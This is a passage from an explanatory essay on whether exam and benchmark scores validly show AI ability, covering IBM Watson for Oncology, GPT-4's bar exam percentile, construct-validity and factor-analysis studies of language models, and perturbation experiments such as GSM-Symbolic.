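| Wu and colleagues | Varied by study | 23% to 96% |

Wu and colleagues also found that simple decision trees, which follow published guidelines like a flowchart, generally agreed with doctors more often than Watson did. The comparison is indirect because the studies covered different patients, but a hospital that wanted agreement with doctors had no obvious need for Watson.

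Agreement with doctors is a poor measure of good advice. A program that copies doctors will agree with them even when they are wrong, and when it disagrees, the agreement rate doesn't show who was right. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) came closer to showing this in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*. At a hospital in Bangkok, they paired Watson's options with the treatments doctors had chosen. Where the two differed, a panel of cancer specialists rated both without knowing which was which.

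In 219 of the 313 pairs, the treatments were identical or the panel accepted both. It rejected only Watson's option in 47 pairs, only the doctors' in 19, and both in 28. Watson's options were therefore acceptable 76 per cent of the time and the doctors' 85 per cent. The panel worked at the same hospital as the doctors and judged by its usual practice, which favoured them. But the study included only cases for which Watson's options were available in Thailand, and several of the researchers worked for IBM. The results suggest that Watson's options were often sensible but somewhat worse than those of the doctors it was meant to help.

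### Where the inference failed

The early steps in Kane's chain from score to decision were sound, because the quiz had clear right answers and Watson did well on thousands of clues it had not seen. The extrapolation to cancer care failed because Watson's method relied on features of the quiz that oncology lacked.

A Jeopardy! clue is a short, edited sentence that contains everything a contestant needs. A patient's record is full of abbreviations, errors and notes by many people, and it may not contain the fact that matters. Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, told STAT that teaching a machine to read records was "a lot harder than anyone thought". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said in Strickland (2019), *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, that the AI systems of the time could not cope with ambiguity in medical text or pick up the subtle clues that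 a doctor would notice.

The clue about the 1974 pardon also has one answer, which anybody can check. STAT reporters watched three Sloan Kettering specialists try to decide what Watson should recommend for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Surgery seldom cured such patients, and little evidence supported the alternatives. One doctor said it was hard to know whether an option belonged in the top category without a trial to support it. Watson's confidence on the quiz was meaningful because IBM could compare its answers with the right ones. In oncology, the doctors' preference served as the right answer, and the training did not account for whether patients lived or died.

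Finally, cancer treatment changes, unlike Jeopardy! facts such as which president Ford pardoned. Sloan Kettering's lead Watson trainer said that a single research presentation had changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week. Watson could not adapt that quickly because its trainers had to add new literature and cases.

### Management, data and marketing

IBM's defenders blame the failures on things other than the technology, and at MD Anderson they have a good case. An IBM executive told BioWorld that the audit "was not an assessment of the technology", and the auditors, who examined contracts and purchasing, had said the same. The project's focus also moved from one type of leukaemia to six and then to lung cancer, and the hospital replaced its records system in 2016 without connecting Watson to the new one. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson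 put IBM Watson on hold* adds that staff told the auditors the system agreed with experts on lung cancer 90 per cent of the time. Good technology could have failed under those conditions, so the lost $62 million is weak evidence that Watson could not do the job. Watson for Oncology is stronger evidence, because it had a committed partner in Sloan Kettering and reached paying hospitals, yet its advice was unreliable.

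Lack of data is a less convincing excuse. Chin said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which groups respond to which treatment, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply data on more. But the available data was one of the differences between Jeopardy! and medicine. IBM could train Watson on thousands of old clues with known answers, and a buyer had no reason to assume that anything comparable existed for cancer.

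Marketing helps explain why hospitals bought the product, but not why its advice was poor. Some buyers may never have believed in the product. According to STAT, a doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM, "We bought it for marketing and with hopes that you would achieve the vision."

By 2018 more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson, according to MM+M, a trade magazine for medical marketing. IBM's health division was bringing in nearly $1 billion a year but losing money. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its health data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. Much of that business came from companies IBM had bought, so the sale is stronger evidence that the division disappointed IBM than of what Watson could do.

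### What a buyer could have asked for in 2011

Watson's win showed that a machine could answer factual questions on any subject (open-domain question answering) at a champion's level and estimate its own chance of being right. Both abilities were far beyond earlier systems.

IBM had published a small test of how well the method transferred. Ferrucci and colleagues tried Watson's software on factual questions from a research competition, which were simpler in form than Jeopardy! clues. In 2010 it got 51 per cent right without adaptation and 67 per cent after the team had added suitable components and retrained it. This was encouraging because it beat programs designed for that competition. But the test also showed that Watson needed extra work to move from one set of factual questions to another, which was a much smaller change than moving to cancer treatment.

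Before signing a contract, a hospital could have asked IBM to repeat the experiment on medicine. It could have supplied a few hundred old patient records, unedited except to remove names, and had specialists judge Watson's advice alongside the original doctors' choices without knowing which was which. The Bangkok study did roughly this with fewer than 300 patients. The hospital could also have asked for a chart like the one IBM published for the quiz, showing how often Watson was right at each level of confidence, and for the same results from a simple flowchart of the guidelines.

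Norden told STAT that IBM should not have had to run a clinical trial first, since nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either. Parachutes don't need a trial because we know what happens to people who jump without them. Cancer patients without Watson still had their doctors, so only a comparison could show whether Watson improved on them.

One Danish hospital compared Watson's advice with its own doctors' choices before deciding whether to buy the system. The two matched in about 33 per cent of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy. The low rate doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, since Danish practice may differ from New York's, but advice that differed so often from its doctors' choices would have been of little use to that hospital.

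## Statistical studies: whether exam scores mean the same for machines as for people

Hospitals took years to learn, by trying Watson on cancer cases, whether its success on a quiz show carried over to medicine. Researchers can check part of the inference from an exam score to practical ability much sooner by comparing a model's exam answers with those of human candidates. The simplest comparison ranks the model against those candidates, but a dispute over the American bar exam showed that such rankings are easy to get wrong.

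### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". American law graduates take the bar exam to qualify as lawyers. The organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain where its figure came from. Martínez (2024) found in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that the figure matched a chart for a February sitting in Illinois. Most February candidates have already failed the exam in July, and they score much lower than other candidates.

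GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. That was near the 90th percentile in February but only about the 68th in July. July candidates also include some who are retaking the exam, so Martínez estimated the scores of first-time candidates alone, and GPT-4 fell to the 62nd percentile. To compare it with qualified lawyers, he then removed everyone who had failed. About 31 per cent of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, so GPT-4 did better than roughly this share of those who passed:

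$$\frac{62-31}{100-31}\approx 45\%$$

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The essay percentiles may be wrong in either direction. The lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays were not trained bar examiners. They compared the essays with sample good answers instead of using the official marking guide, and at first they knew which essays were the model's. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result but found that it depended on the prompt. When simply told to answer the question, GPT-4 got 71 per cent right, which would put it at the 64th percentile of first-timers. With worked examples in the prompt, it got almost 80 per cent, which would put it at the 87th.

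The researchers who had run the original test rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. A score of 298 is a clear pass whatever the comparison group, so GPT-4's ability to pass was not in dispute. The disagreement is now only of historical interest because OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 with much stronger models, but any percentile a developer announces still depends on who else sat the exam.

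### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised another objection in the same month. They suspected contamination because of GPT-4's results on problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021. It could regularly solve easy problems published before 5 September that year, but none published after 12 September. Contest problems don't become harder in a single week, so GPT-4 had probably memorised solutions to the older ones.

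OpenAI had checked for contamination by searching the training data for passages that matched the exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor called this method brittle, because it can miss a question if someone has changed its wording or numbers. Their own evidence didn't show that GPT-4 had seen any bar exam questions, and it doesn't apply to later models.

They also objected to professional exams in general, even when every question is new. Lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, and critics had long complained that such exams measure practical skill poorly in people. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the problem is worse with language models, which can memorise far more than any person. Martínez makes the related point that GPT-4 in effect took the bar exam with the books open, while human candidates sit it without books.

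### Are the same questions hard?

Two candidates can get the same total by answering different questions correctly. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared people and models question by question. It used the exams that Spain held in January 2026 for entry to specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Each exam has about 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, and candidates lose a point for each wrong answer.

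The researchers gave the 839 valid questions to GPT-5.2 and three of Anthropic's Claude models: Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. They used three levels of reasoning effort for GPT-5.2 and gave every version both a neutral prompt and an expert one. They ran each of the 12 resulting configurations once. The best got 795 questions right, or 94.8 per cent. In medicine it missed one question out of 203, while the average candidate got about 65 per cent right.

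The researchers then calculated each question's item facility, the share of test-takers who answer it correctly, separately for the candidates and the 12 configurations. If the questions draw on the same ability in both groups, the ones that most people miss should also be the ones that models miss. For the 828 questions with complete data, the rank correlation between human and machine facility was 0.40, where 1 would mean an identical order of difficulty.

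That figure could be low just because the exams were too easy for the models. All 12 configurations answered 668 of the questions correctly, and the correlation can't reflect any differences in difficulty among those. To allow for this, García-Hidalgo and his colleagues simulated what would happen if people and machines shared one scale of difficulty and the machines were simply better by a fixed amount, $\Delta$. In its simplest form, the assumption is:

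$$\log\frac{m_i}{1-m_i}=\log\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}+\Delta$$

Here $h_i$ is the chance that a person answers question $i$ correctly and $m_i$ is the chance that a machine does. If $\Delta$ were 3, for example, a machine would have a 95 per cent chance on a question that half of people get right, and an 83 per cent chance on one that a fifth get right.

The researchers chose the value of $\Delta$ that matched the models' real average and ran the simulation 2,000 times. The expected correlation was 0.63, and no run gave one as low as 0.40. The simulation also predicted about 51 questions that fewer than half of the candidates would answer correctly but every configuration would get right, and there were 147. So the models did not behave like very good human candidates, who would have found the same questions hardest as other candidates did.

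The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the 12 configurations came from only four models, and versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions. Their combined results are therefore a rougher measure of difficulty than those of 12 unrelated test-takers, and this alone would lower the correlation. García-Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that the configurations are related and that their simulation rules out only one version of the single-scale idea.

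They also checked whether models choose the same wrong answers as people. When a configuration made a mistake, it picked the wrong answer most popular with people 63.7 per cent of the time. Random picks among the wrong options would give 33 per cent, but some wrong options are much more tempting than others, and a test-taker who chose each as often as people do would have picked the most popular one 64.9 per cent of the time. The difference between 63.7 and 64.9 per cent was well within the margin of error. This result gives no sign that models make a different kind of mistake from people, but it doesn't show that they share people's misconceptions.

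The researchers did not test for contamination, and the models may have learned from earlier exams with similar questions. They had only totals for the human candidates, not each person's answers, so they could not formally test measurement invariance. The results come from a single year and one exam format. The researchers conclude that a model's high score is not equivalent to a human's as evidence of professional competence, and they leave open how well the models would do in a clinic.

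In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a starker mismatch on a much simpler task. They gave 54 freely downloadable models, most of them fairly small, text versions of 13 psychological tests. The models correctly repeated nine digits in order 75 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for people. But they correctly repeated three digits backwards only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people. A person who can repeat nine digits can almost certainly reverse three. The gap was smaller among the larger models. The digits remained in the models' input as they answered, so the test didn't measure their memory, but it does show that how hard a task is for people can be a very poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

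### Does one score predict others?

Even if different questions are hard for models than for people, a good exam score might still predict that a model will do well on other tests. Psychologists study this question in people using a method called factor analysis. Pupils who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry, and factor analysis explains such patterns by assuming that a few hidden quantities, called factors, affect many scores. With a single factor, each test score follows the equation given earlier for measurement invariance, with the factor in place of the construct. A computer looks for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between the tests, where each loading is the strength of the factor's effect on one test. If one factor accounts for most of the variation, a single score reveals a lot about the others.

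Researchers apply the method to AI by treating each model as a pupil and each benchmark as a test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls this analogy "mathematical (rather than cognitive)", because the equation works for any kind of test-taker.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as closely (0.68) as those in the same category (0.79). In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor explained 90 per cent of the variation across five benchmarks, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in typical studies of people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure for models at 75 per cent, using a much larger sample of 156 models.

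| Test-takers | Tests | Variation explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|
| People | Typical sets of cognitive tests | 40–60% |
| 19 models (Krakauer) | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| 156 models (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*) | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| 54 models (Hou and colleagues) | 13 psychological tests | 39% |

The methods differ somewhat, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, they are good evidence that a model that outscores other models on one well-known benchmark will usually outscore them on others. Someone who knows only that a new model has the best score in biology can reasonably guess that it is also strong in mathematics.

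Part of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ability. Some of Epoch AI's data range from GPT-2, released in 2019, to a model from late 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Similarly, vocabulary rises with shoe size among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age. Among models of similar age, one score may predict another much less well. Krakauer found that the main factor's share fell from 92 per cent among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. But the later group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend.

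### What the common factor is

Age was a simple common cause of the children's scores. For models, the obvious candidate is size, the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in a model. In the tests by Hou and colleagues, a model's level of the main factor correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of its size. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers who apply factor analysis to models often measure size and call it an ability.

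Kearns built a statistical model in which an AI system's size affects several abilities, and those abilities affect its benchmark scores. The model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on held-back benchmarks more accurately than methods based on size.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Kearns describes an earlier analysis of 591 models in which size accounted for only a quarter of the variation in the common factor. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size from every test, the main factor still explained 27 per cent of the variation, down from 39. Size may also give a model real abilities, much as age does for a child, so the factor could be important even though it tracks size.

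Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

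The difference matters a great deal to someone like Gates, who took an AI's result on a biology exam as a sign that it could help develop new medicines. In a deep world, that would be a fair guess. In a contingent world, an AI that scored well in biology would do well on other tasks only if developers had worked on those too, and they may not have worked on the one he cared about.

Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. After the main factor, the next largest pattern in its data separated models that were good at operating computers and completing long tasks, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, from models with the opposite profile. The models at the top of this scale were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". It seemed to reflect what Anthropic had chosen to work on. The pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not consider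 the question settled. A better test would be an unusual task that no developer had prepared for, but outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on.

### A definition of AGI built from human tests

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to avoid relying on any one exam. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and test for it with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. Their ten broad abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analysis on people. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total score, and 100 per cent means AGI.

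By this measure GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, though both scores are now dated. GPT-4, which had earned an A on Caplan's midterm, got none of the 10 points for reasoning about unfamiliar problems. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing new long-term memories.

According to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, people's scores on tests of the same broad ability are correlated, so a psychologist can give a few of these tests and infer the scores on the rest. Researchers have not been able to show that this works for models. In the analysis of 591 models that Kearns describes, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to sort benchmark scores into abilities from the theory, but the scores did not fit. They had to settle for one general factor and a second that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

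Hou and colleagues found something similar when they sorted their 13 tests into five groups that psychologists would recognise, such as working memory and cognitive control. They checked whether a model's scores on all but one of the tests in a group helped to predict its score on the remaining one. The groups helped slightly, but about 15 per cent of all possible random groupings did at least as well. This doesn't prove that models lack the human structure, because people took the original tests rather than the text versions, and the comparison with human data was too imprecise to establish a difference.

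The problem mostly affects partial scores. A system that could do every task Hendrycks and colleagues list would be very capable whatever the structure of its abilities, and they say that their score does not directly predict automation. But a score of 57 per cent is hard to interpret. An adult who wrote and calculated perfectly but could not form new memories would have a neurological disorder, and we would not describe her as 57 per cent of a well-educated person.

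### What benchmarks can support

Most benchmarks come with much less justification than this definition requires. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. They started with more than 46,000 papers, narrowed them down using keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts read those that remained. About 78 per cent of the benchmark papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

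The experts had to use judgement, and two who read the same paper agreed only moderately well. Even so, the counts suggest that about half of these benchmarks came with no argument that they measured what their names implied.

Benchmarks have still been very useful to researchers. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about them, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied how they drove progress anyway. In 2012, for example, a neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, and many researchers switched to such networks. They could compare methods without knowing whether ImageNet measured vision in general, because every program was tested on the same pictures. But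 a hospital needs to know whether a program can read its scans, and a ranking against other programs doesn't show that.

About 38 per cent of the benchmarks in the review drew on human exams or other existing material, and Bean and colleagues explain how this can mislead. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A student who solves them can also solve versions with larger numbers, if more slowly. Language models often struggle with larger numbers, so a high AIME score would not show that a model could solve those versions.

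## Experiments on models: what happens when the test is changed

An exam score may not show the same ability in a model as it does in a person. Researchers can check directly whether a model has the ability its score suggests by changing the question, for example by replacing small numbers with large ones, and seeing whether the model still answers correctly.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

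In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone may believe that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. Every haiku she writes will be wrong in the same way, and an examiner will soon notice. An exam therefore doesn't need to include every possible question about a concept, only enough to rule out the mistakes that people actually make.

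To state this exactly, let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as poems that might be haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$, which gives 1 to the texts that count as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. If $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have, a keystone is a minimal set of texts $S$ for which

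$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

Anyone who judges every text in the keystone correctly must have understood the concept. Suppose the only mistakes people make about haiku are thinking that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or that any three-line poem counts. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone, because only someone who knows the real rule would reject it.

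Now let $\mathcal{F}_l$ be the set of interpretations that language models can have. If $\mathcal{F}_l=\mathcal{F}_h$, a keystone tests models as well as it tests people. Otherwise, a model may judge the whole keystone correctly and still have the wrong interpretation:

$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S,\quad\text{but}\quad f\neq f^*$$

Mancoridis and her colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend, for when a model answers test questions correctly without understanding the concept. For example, a program that recognised haiku by words like "blossom" and "frog" would correctly reject a 5-8-5 poem about a bus, but it would also reject a perfect haiku about a bus. Examiners don't think to test for that mistake because no person makes it.

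This argument means that a human exam isn't guaranteed to work on a machine, but it doesn't prove that any particular exam fails. The exam might happen to catch a model's strange misunderstandings. Mancoridis and her colleagues accept that a model scoring 95 per cent on a random sample of AP questions should get about 95 per cent on other AP questions. They doubt that the score predicts how well the model will do other kinds of task, such as developing the new medicines that Gates had in mind.

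### Defining a concept and using it

To find out how common potemkin understanding is, the researchers chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used the definition of each concept as its keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly.

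| Task | Example | Published failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant (imperfect) rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strategy that is always best | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku with a missing section | 0.40 | 40% |

The published classification rate is twice the share of wrong answers. A model that guesses yes or no will be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 the score for guessing. They did not scale the other two rates, because a model cannot do those tasks, such as writing a haiku, by guessing.

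In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then had to end a line with a word that rhymed with "out", and it chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no. A person who knew both the scheme and the sounds would be very unlikely to choose "soft".

A critic on the forum LessWrong pointed out in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, though, that a definition is a weak keystone because students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and her colleagues partly answered this by simulating a stricter keystone, which also required several correct classifications. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions.

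The critic's other main complaint, that the study has no human baseline, is harder to answer. The researchers argue from examples that people who understand the concepts would not make the models' mistakes. That is convincing for "out" and "soft", but less so for the bias questions, where models had to judge posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" and the researchers treated the opinions of hired behavioural scientists as correct. Even the critic guesses that people would make fewer errors than the models, whose error rate the critic puts at 20 to 30 per cent. The critic underestimated the models' errors by halving all three published rates, when only the classification rate had been doubled.

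Mancoridis and her colleagues also tested whether models are consistent. A model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, but DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, did so only about 2 per cent of the time. R1 still got 39 per cent of the generation tasks and 52 per cent of the editing tasks wrong, so consistency is a poor substitute for checking the answers.

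All seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat on newer models, which may fail much less often. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on these failure rates, because it would apply to any system whose mistakes differ from ours.

### Distracting sentences and altered numbers

Researchers were changing tests in this way well before chatbots. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang, at Stanford, studied programs that read a paragraph and answered questions about it. They added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but didn't change the answer. The average score of 16 programs fell from 75 to 36 per cent. The added sentence hardly affected people, according to Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* (2020).

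The linguist Christopher Potts illustrates this with a program that might learn from a passage that Father Christmas is also called Santa Claus, but lose track of that fact if the same sentence mentions that he isn't the Easter Bunny. Programs of that period relied heavily on which words were close together. In early 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba scored slightly above people on the original reading test, prompting a headline that robots were better at reading than humans. Jia and Liang had already shown that a system could score well on that test using a method that fails when someone adds a sentence.

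The best-known later study of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024. They turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, into templates. *LPDS* (2026) describes how a template keeps the steps of the solution but lets researchers change the names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, and adding one irrelevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, so the correct total is 190. When the researchers added that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, some models subtracted five.

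Part of the evidence in GSM-Symbolic, which many people took to show that language models only imitate reasoning, has turned out to be weak. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) retested 20 models and found that only eight had a larger drop on the altered names and numbers than chance would produce. The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the drop in several cases. A model that adds 7 and 8 correctly but makes mistakes adding 4,738 and 2,965 has a problem with arithmetic, as many people do. Only two of the 20 models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

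If altering a test makes its questions harder as well as less familiar, a lower score doesn't show which change was responsible. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping the numbers in the new questions close in size to the originals, or by giving both versions to people to see whether the new one is harder.

Stronger models also cope much better with distractions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Distracting text caused only one model to collapse, the small and old GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger models largely coped with changes of format and wording. Some of this improvement may come from training on the GSM-Symbolic templates, which are public. Even so, the 65 per cent figure describes the models of 2024 rather than language models in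 general.

### Easy questions, every time

A model can also answer a question correctly once and get it wrong on the next attempt. Exams rarely measure this, because examiners don't ask a student the same question repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, introduces a benchmark that does. Its title plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

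The new exam, published in November, has 544 questions that people should find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and his colleagues keep 432 of the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

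They tested 18 models. The top five answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and all five reached 100 per cent when one correct answer in four attempts was enough. Under the strictest rule, a model passed a family of four questions only if it answered all four correctly on every attempt. The top five averaged 85.8 per cent under this rule, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest with 92.4 per cent.

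The strict score would have been much lower if the mistakes had been random. With four attempts at each of four questions, a family requires 16 correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with each answer independent of the others, would manage that in only

$$0.97^{16}\approx 61\%$$

of families. The top five did far better, so their mistakes must have been concentrated in certain families. If 3 per cent of all answers were wrong and they all fell in the 14 per cent of families that the models failed, about one answer in five was wrong in those families. On such tasks, a model usually succeeds but can't be relied on, and an exam that asks once will usually miss the weakness.

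People might not score perfectly under this rule either. Someone who makes a careless mistake on one easy question in a hundred would pass only about 85 per cent of the families, since $0.99^{16}\approx 0.85$. The top models' 85.8 per cent is therefore hard to judge without a score for people who answered the same questions the same number of times.

The scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers chose questions likely to expose failures. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts. They also required "shock value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd for such a capable system. This was a sensible way to find weaknesses, but someone could make people look unreliable in the same way, by collecting tasks they find surprisingly hard, such as repeating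 nine digits.

Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the most common kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. A model that misreads a diagram may still reason correctly from its misreading, so these results are better evidence of how well models perceive images than of how well they reason. They matter most to someone who wants a model to read scans or watch an experiment.

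### Rules for languages that nobody speaks

The experiments above looked for failures hidden by good scores. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) looked instead for successes that shallow methods could not explain. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, and people often use it for the view that language models only recombine patterns of words without grasping meaning. Zimmerman and her colleagues tested a strong version of this view with invented languages. They described each language in ordinary English, gave no examples, and designed the rules so that familiar patterns would lead to wrong answers.

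Researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3, and Qwen3 with and without step-by-step thinking, and collected 50 responses from each model to every rule. They also searched eight large collections of training text for samples of their prompts and answers, and found nothing relevant.

One set of rules used pairs of letters that are rare in English. In one condition, the prompt listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. In another, it described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's stories, the rare pairs made up about 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs in the first condition and 57 per cent in the second. If the model had merely repeated the prompt, they would have been about equally common in both. Llama-3, which had no training in following instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two conditions.

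A second set required models to add an irrelevant verb after each verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". Verbs that appear close together in English usually have related meanings, so a model following familiar patterns would add a related one. When the prompt also required the added verb to have an unrelated meaning, every model chose less closely related verbs.

The hardest task was a translation with about 17 rules, in which the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 with thinking did best, with a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. The median was 0.06 for GPT-4o and zero for OLMo-2 and Llama-3. A few responses matched exactly.

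Even a few exact matches are strong evidence, because it is very hard to produce the right string of unfamiliar symbols by chance or by imitating English. One solved problem refuted Bubeck's belief that no GPT-type model could reason for the same reason. The result holds even though the tested models are old, because later models don't change what earlier ones did. Zimmerman and her colleagues claim to have shown only that models can form and use some abstractions, not that they reason or have human-like understanding.

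Zimmerman and her colleagues nevertheless tell readers to be wary of benchmarks. OLMo-2 had scored 87.6 per cent on GSM8K, yet showed no clear sign of following the rules of the hardest translation. They think the most likely explanation for such gaps is that at least some benchmarks don't measure the abilities they are supposed to measure.

The gap alone is weak support for that conclusion. Most people, including many with excellent marks in mathematics, could not apply 17 unfamiliar rules correctly after reading them once, and we would not conclude that their mathematics exams were invalid. The researchers also concede that a model may have understood a rule but had trouble producing the right symbols. They could learn more by giving the same prompts to a class of students. If students who do well at mathematics could follow the rules and OLMo-2 could not, its GSM8K score would have hidden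 a real difference between the model and the students.

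## Experiments on people: how observers generalise from a correct answer

People usually decide what to use a model for after seeing only a few of its answers. If its mistakes differ from a person's, those answers may be a poor guide to the rest. Several research groups have run experiments on what people infer from a few answers.

### One scale of ability and one of difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge machines with a mental model that works well for other people. In this model, each test-taker has a single level of ability, $\theta$, and each question has a single level of difficulty, $\delta$. The chance of a correct answer, $p(\theta,\delta)$, rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Ability also makes a bigger proportional difference on hard questions. If $\theta'$ is greater than $\theta$ and $\delta'$ is greater than $\delta$,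 then

$$\frac{p(\theta',\delta')}{p(\theta,\delta')}\ \ge\ \frac{p(\theta',\delta)}{p(\theta,\delta)}$$

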